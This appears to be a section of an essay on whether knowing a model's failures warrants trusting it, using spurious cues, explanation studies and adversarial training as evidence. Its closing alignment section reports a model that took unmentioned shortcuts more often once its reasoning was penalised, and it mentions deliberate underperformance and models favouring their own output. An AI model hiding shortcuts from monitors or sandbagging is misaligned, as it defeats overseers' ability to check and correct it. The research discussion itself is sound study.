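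A larger difference appeared when Epoch's staff graded work by hand. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks drawn from Epoch's own work. The two newest models were roughly tied on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on these tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models completed any task to the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

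The 17 points come from a small set of tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that the previous round, in October, had only 11. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two companies' leading models both scored 65% in that round. The ranking also depends on the kind of work tested. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as law, biology and chip design, but found it weak at software engineering. Hong's result is therefore better evidence that the index can miss large differences than that Fable is the better model in general.

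Regrouping test examples into skill-slices, like dividing cow pictures into subgroups, can only reveal weaknesses that the test data cover. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, while real work requires models to gather context and use tools.

The most usable findings in the November study are descriptions that people wrote after reading the models' work. Hong found that in research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That preference is a reason for caution about automated methods, in which one model often judges material it produced. In the skill study, GPT-4o named the skills, wrote the probing questions and judged whether the answers were consistent. Other companies' models and people checked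 only the naming of the skills.

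## Whether knowing a model's failures justifies trusting it

Suppose a developer tells a wildlife charity that its image classifier often misses otters out of water, which average accuracy would not have shown. Under the fifth premise, the charity should trust the classifier only as far as it knows where the classifier works. But the charity has learned where the classifier fails, which is different from knowing where it works, and much of the difficulty with the premise comes from that difference.

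### Feeling trust and having grounds for it

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) say that users trust an AI model when they believe it can keep to a "contract" (a particular thing it is supposed to do) and accept the risk that it won't. A model is trustworthy for a contract if it can in fact keep to it, so people can trust a model that isn't trustworthy or distrust one that is.

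On this account, trust is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and colleagues suggest testing this by making the model worse or better and seeing whether the user's trust changes. If the charity trusts the classifier because the app looks polished, its trust would not change if the classifier's accuracy dropped, so that trust is unwarranted even if the classifier happens to be good.

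Some of Moayeri's claims are about what raises or lowers people's trust, such as his prediction that transparency will increase it. Experiments could confirm these claims even if the resulting trust were misplaced. Other claims are about whether trust is warranted. He says that high validation accuracy gives a false sense of security, promises "better informing when models can be trusted to work reliably for all", and sets the goal of learning when a system works as expected.

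Other researchers also conflate raising trust with warranting it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations…* (2026) lists raising trust as a reason for making models transparent. It also repeats the second premise, that validation data often share the training data's cues. Only the claims about warranted trust can support the fifth premise. An honest list of faults may well lower a user's trust, which is the right result if the model is bad.

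Jacovi and colleagues also give a good argument for the premise. They imagine a yes-or-no classifier that is right 50% of the time. Users then learn from an explanation that it does better on some kinds of input than on others. Its accuracy hasn't changed, but users can now rely on it for the kinds it handles better and ignore it for the rest. They conclude that trusting a model's correctness really means trusting that users can see which patterns separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

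### What the charity can infer about other pictures

The warning about land otters justifies checking any picture of a dry riverbank in which the classifier reports no otter. The charity can follow this rule because anyone can see whether a picture shows water without knowing whether it shows an otter. But the charity can't conclude that any particular answer is wrong, since the classifier may still find many of the otters on land.

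Concluding that the classifier is safe on pictures with water takes much more evidence. An accuracy of 95% on otters in water would itself be an average. The classifier could be right on 100% of the pictures taken in daylight, if those were nine-tenths of the total, and on only 50% of those taken at night. Moayeri's objection to average accuracy therefore also applies within every subgroup.

The samples may also be small, since the spurious gap uses only ten validation pictures at each end of a class. If the classifier's true accuracy on otters in water were 74%, it would still get all ten right about one time in 20. A test made up only of otters also leaves out false alarms. A classifier that treats water as a sign of an otter might report otters in pictures of beavers.

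It is even unclear which otters the classifier is likely to miss. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that poor accuracy on a subgroup may not show whether the failures come from one misleading cue, several cues or a lack of useful evidence. If the absence of water causes the errors, the classifier should also miss otters on snow and grass. If the cause is that otters curl up on land, it may miss a curled-up otter in the shallows but recognize one running across a road.

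So the known failure is a good reason to distrust the classifier in one place, but only a weak reason to trust it anywhere else. Jacovi and colleagues hold that trusting a model because of its behaviour means trusting the evaluation, which has to use examples like those the model will be used on. The charity would learn more about whether to rely on the classifier by testing it on a labelled sample of pictures from its own cameras.

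### Failures that the data do not contain

The charity also has to worry about failures that nobody has found. Moayeri and colleagues concede that spuriosity rankings detect only a subset of spurious cues. A wider search would find more, but Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that a method that depends on a dataset can't find failures whose triggers are missing from it. This limit applies to spuriosity rankings, PRIME and skill-slices, which all sort existing data. If no otter in the collection wears a tracking harness, ranking the pictures can't show how a harness would affect the model's predictions.

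Casper and colleagues studied such failures by planting 12 of them in an ImageNet classifier. They altered or relabelled a small share of the training pictures so that each trigger would produce a particular wrong label. Pasting a smiley face into a picture made the classifier label it "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time, and a fork made it choose "cicada" 30.8% of the time. Accuracy on clean validation pictures fell by only 2.9 points, which gave little sign of the 12 faults.

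They then tried 16 tools that highlight the parts of a picture behind a model's answer. Even on pictures containing a trigger, most of the tools struggled to locate it better than a simple edge detector did. Tools that generate possible triggers without a dataset were more useful but still left much room for improvement. The experiment shows that a model can have serious faults while its test score stays nearly the same. It doesn't show how many such faults ordinary classifiers have, because planted faults tend to be unusually strong associations.

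One reply is that a partial list is better than none, and that automation keeps extending it. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes a method that finds spurious cues from the relations between concepts inside a vision model, without human annotation. Its examples include cues for freight cars and hummingbirds. Starting from the model's internals might reveal cues that a search of the data would miss. But even with a longer list, the charity wouldn't know how many failures remain.

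A better reply is to claim less. Jacovi and colleagues treat every contract as limited to a context. The charity could trust the classifier only to find otters in daylight pictures from its own river cameras. It would then need to worry only about failures at those cameras, and it could estimate how common they are from a labelled sample, even if nobody could describe them. The charity would have to repeat the check when conditions changed, for example when the river froze. Moayeri also says that reliability takes "a continual effort".

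I think this reply works for narrow uses, but it changes the argument. Most of the support for trust now comes from plain accuracy on a representative sample, and the list of known failures mainly helps the charity decide what to check. No such sample exists for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list its uses in advance.

### What people do with the information

A good explanation helps little if people misread it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate how likely they were to recommend dog-breed classifiers for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of the classifiers were sound, while others relied on a cue the researchers had planted in the training pictures.

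The researchers warned one of two groups of participants about possible spurious cues. Participants saw the classifier's predictions either alone or with one of three explanations: a heatmap of the influential parts of the picture, scores for named concepts, or the training pictures that had most influenced the prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
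|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, all three explanations lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants did not clearly reject the model. Only participants who were warned and saw concept scores clearly rejected it. Participants who saw influential training pictures gave sound and faulty models the same rating.

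Heatmaps could also raise false alarms. When the researchers added a visible tag to dog pictures, heatmaps from non-faulty models often highlighted the tag. These heatmaps scored 0.73 to 0.81 for similarity to the heatmap expected of a faulty model, and the researchers count anything above 0.75 as high.

Moayeri could answer that these participants had to work out the cue for themselves, whereas a failure description names it. The bottom row of the table suggests that a general warning isn't enough, because warned participants who saw no explanation still gave the faulty model a 4. But a charity told about otters on land would learn the specific cue and the classifier's accuracy without it, and this study didn't test that combination.

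*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers another reply, that some explanations may be effective for unknown cues after all. Because it proposes a way to compare explanation methods, it is better evidence about what explanations contain than about what people notice in them.

Other tools group a model's errors and leave people to describe the pattern in each group. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether those descriptions are right. They showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 pictures of an object, such as a giraffe or broccoli, along with whether a model had detected it. Some groups came from DOMINO, the clustering method that Rezaei and colleagues criticised, some came from a similar tool called PLANESPOT, and the rest were random samples of errors. Each student wrote 12 descriptions of where the model did badly,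 making 180 in total.

The researchers then gathered pictures that fit each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those pictures was at least 20 points below its accuracy on the whole class. Among the 136 descriptions with enough pictures to check, 73% of DOMINO's were correct, compared with 49% of PLANESPOT's and 35% of those for random errors. Only the difference between DOMINO and random errors was statistically significant. DOMINO did much better than its odd automatic captions would suggest, perhaps because people wrote the descriptions used in this test.

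Descriptions that fit the pictures closely were no more likely to be correct. Those that matched at least 15 of the 20 pictures were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on the two tools. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the tools favour errors, so they can make a whole group look worse than it is. Similarly, 15 pictures of otters on land that the classifier missed would look convincing even if it had recognised hundreds of others on land. The students also disagreed about what they saw. All three who viewed a group gave equivalent descriptions in only 25% of cases, and three different ones in 30%.

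Spuriosity rankings and PRIME avoid part of this problem because they calculate accuracy on pictures chosen for their content, including those the model got right. These results are therefore a reason to prefer Moayeri's approach over giving people clusters of errors, though they don't show that people use its output well.

A newer set of experiments measures how well people can predict a classifier's decisions, which is closer to what the charity needs. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), uninformative explanations made participants worse at this, which suggests that a wrong explanation is worse than no explanation. An incorrect description such as "fails at night" might also make people's predictions worse. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants mark concepts that a classifier should not use. The instructions first explain spurious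 cues, using wolves and snow as an example, so these participants are closer to Adebayo's warned group than to users who don't suspect a problem.

None of these studies tests whether people given an accurate description of a model's failures rely on the model less where it fails, without also relying on it less elsewhere. The test Jacovi and colleagues propose could do this. Researchers would change the classifier's accuracy on land otters, update the description and see whether people's reliance changed to match.

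### When one repair causes another fault

Suppose the supplier retrains the charity's classifier to resist tampering. The charity's list of failures describes the old version, and the new one may be worse on land. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) explain why in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, starting with a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. In their setting, only the core features determine the right answer, but the spurious features are correlated with them. With enough data, ordinary training gives the spurious features no weight.

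In adversarial training, an attacker changes the features slightly before each prediction, and the model learns to keep its worst error small. If the model's ordinary error on an example is e, its weights are θ and the attacker's budget is ε, the worst squared error is:

(|e| + ε‖θ‖)²

Here ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights. When the weights are large, a small change in the features can change the prediction a lot. Shrinking the weights can therefore help, even if the model's ordinary predictions get slightly worse.

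A simplified example shows how this favours spurious features. Suppose that a single core feature has a weight of 1, and that a spurious feature almost always has the same value. The model can predict nearly as well by giving each a weight of 0.5. The benefit depends on what limits the attacker:

- An ℓ2 budget limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered features. The size of the weights is then the square root of the sum of their squares, which falls from 1 to √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71. The attacker can move the prediction 29% less.
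- An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each feature separately, so the attacker can alter both at no extra cost. The size of the weights is now their sum, which stays at 1, and the model gains nothing. If the spurious feature were three times as large as the core one, though, a weight of one-third on it alone would give the same prediction and cut the attacker's effect by two-thirds.

Small alterations are therefore less effective against the otter classifier when it uses the water as well as the animal, but the classifier does worse when the water is missing. In simulations with two core and three spurious features, performance fell more for models that used all five than for models limited to the core features once the researchers disrupted the spurious correlation.

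The researchers then compared 20 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In 95% of the training pictures, the bird appears against its usual background. All ten models trained with an ℓ2 budget, and six of the ten trained with an ℓ∞ budget, had a larger gap in accuracy between usual and unusual backgrounds than the ordinary classifier did.

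ImageNet-9 tests replace each picture's background with one from the same class or from a random class. Nine of the ℓ2 models and five of the ℓ∞ models lost more accuracy from random backgrounds than ordinary models did. One ℓ2 model lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for its ordinary counterpart.

Adversarially trained models are less accurate on ImageNet, so for ObjectNet the researchers measured how much of its ImageNet accuracy each model kept. Adversarially trained models kept a smaller share than ordinary ones on ObjectNet's household photographs, but about the same share on ImageNet pictures with added blur or noise, which leave the usual background in place. ObjectNet also changes the objects' rotation and the camera's viewpoint, so it is weaker evidence about backgrounds than the other two tests.

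These results are strong evidence that ℓ2 adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds. For ℓ∞ training, five or six models out of ten is about what we would expect by chance, so the paper's general claim about adversarially trained classifiers is too broad. The theory also assumes that core and spurious features are completely separate, which Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge may not be true in practice.

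The trade-off is a reason to measure again after each repair. The supplier could recalculate the spurious gap with little work, because the pictures are already ranked, and would see whether the new version relied more on water. But the supplier would still miss a new dependence on a cue for which nobody had ranked the pictures. The charity should therefore trust only the version that someone has tested.

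### The connection with alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend. In the dissertation's introduction, Moayeri discusses reliability, safety and fairness, and uses "alignment" only in technical senses, such as matching one model's representations to another's. This is no basis for attributing a view on AI alignment to him.

In both subjects, good behaviour in training can depend on a cue that later fails. Experiments with a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, show how this happens with text. When all the code in the training examples was in Spanish and all the prose was in English, the model learned to sort passages by language and then misclassified Spanish prose and English code.

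The experiments tested hundreds of pairs drawn from 37 features and gave each feature a strength score, much like a chess rating. For pairs left out of the calculation, the scores were right more than 92% of the time about which feature the model would follow. Lying, harmful advice and agreement with a user's false claims were among the weakest features. A developer who trains a monitor to detect lies could therefore end up with one that detects something else the lying examples had in common.

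Naming the intended feature in the instructions usually helped when the whole model was retrained, but barely helped a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The conditions were deliberately extreme, because the two features always appeared together in training. Real data often contain a few exceptions, like cows on beaches, and a model could learn the difference from them.

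In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which it accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Google found that shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The comparison with image cues fails here because, in Google's case, training changed the evidence that people would have used to find the shortcuts. Testing a classifier on otters leaves the water in the pictures, and anyone can check the water's effect by trying pictures of otters on land. Test cases are also harder to collect for a behaviour like deliberate underperformance, because researchers may have no genuine examples of the model doing it.
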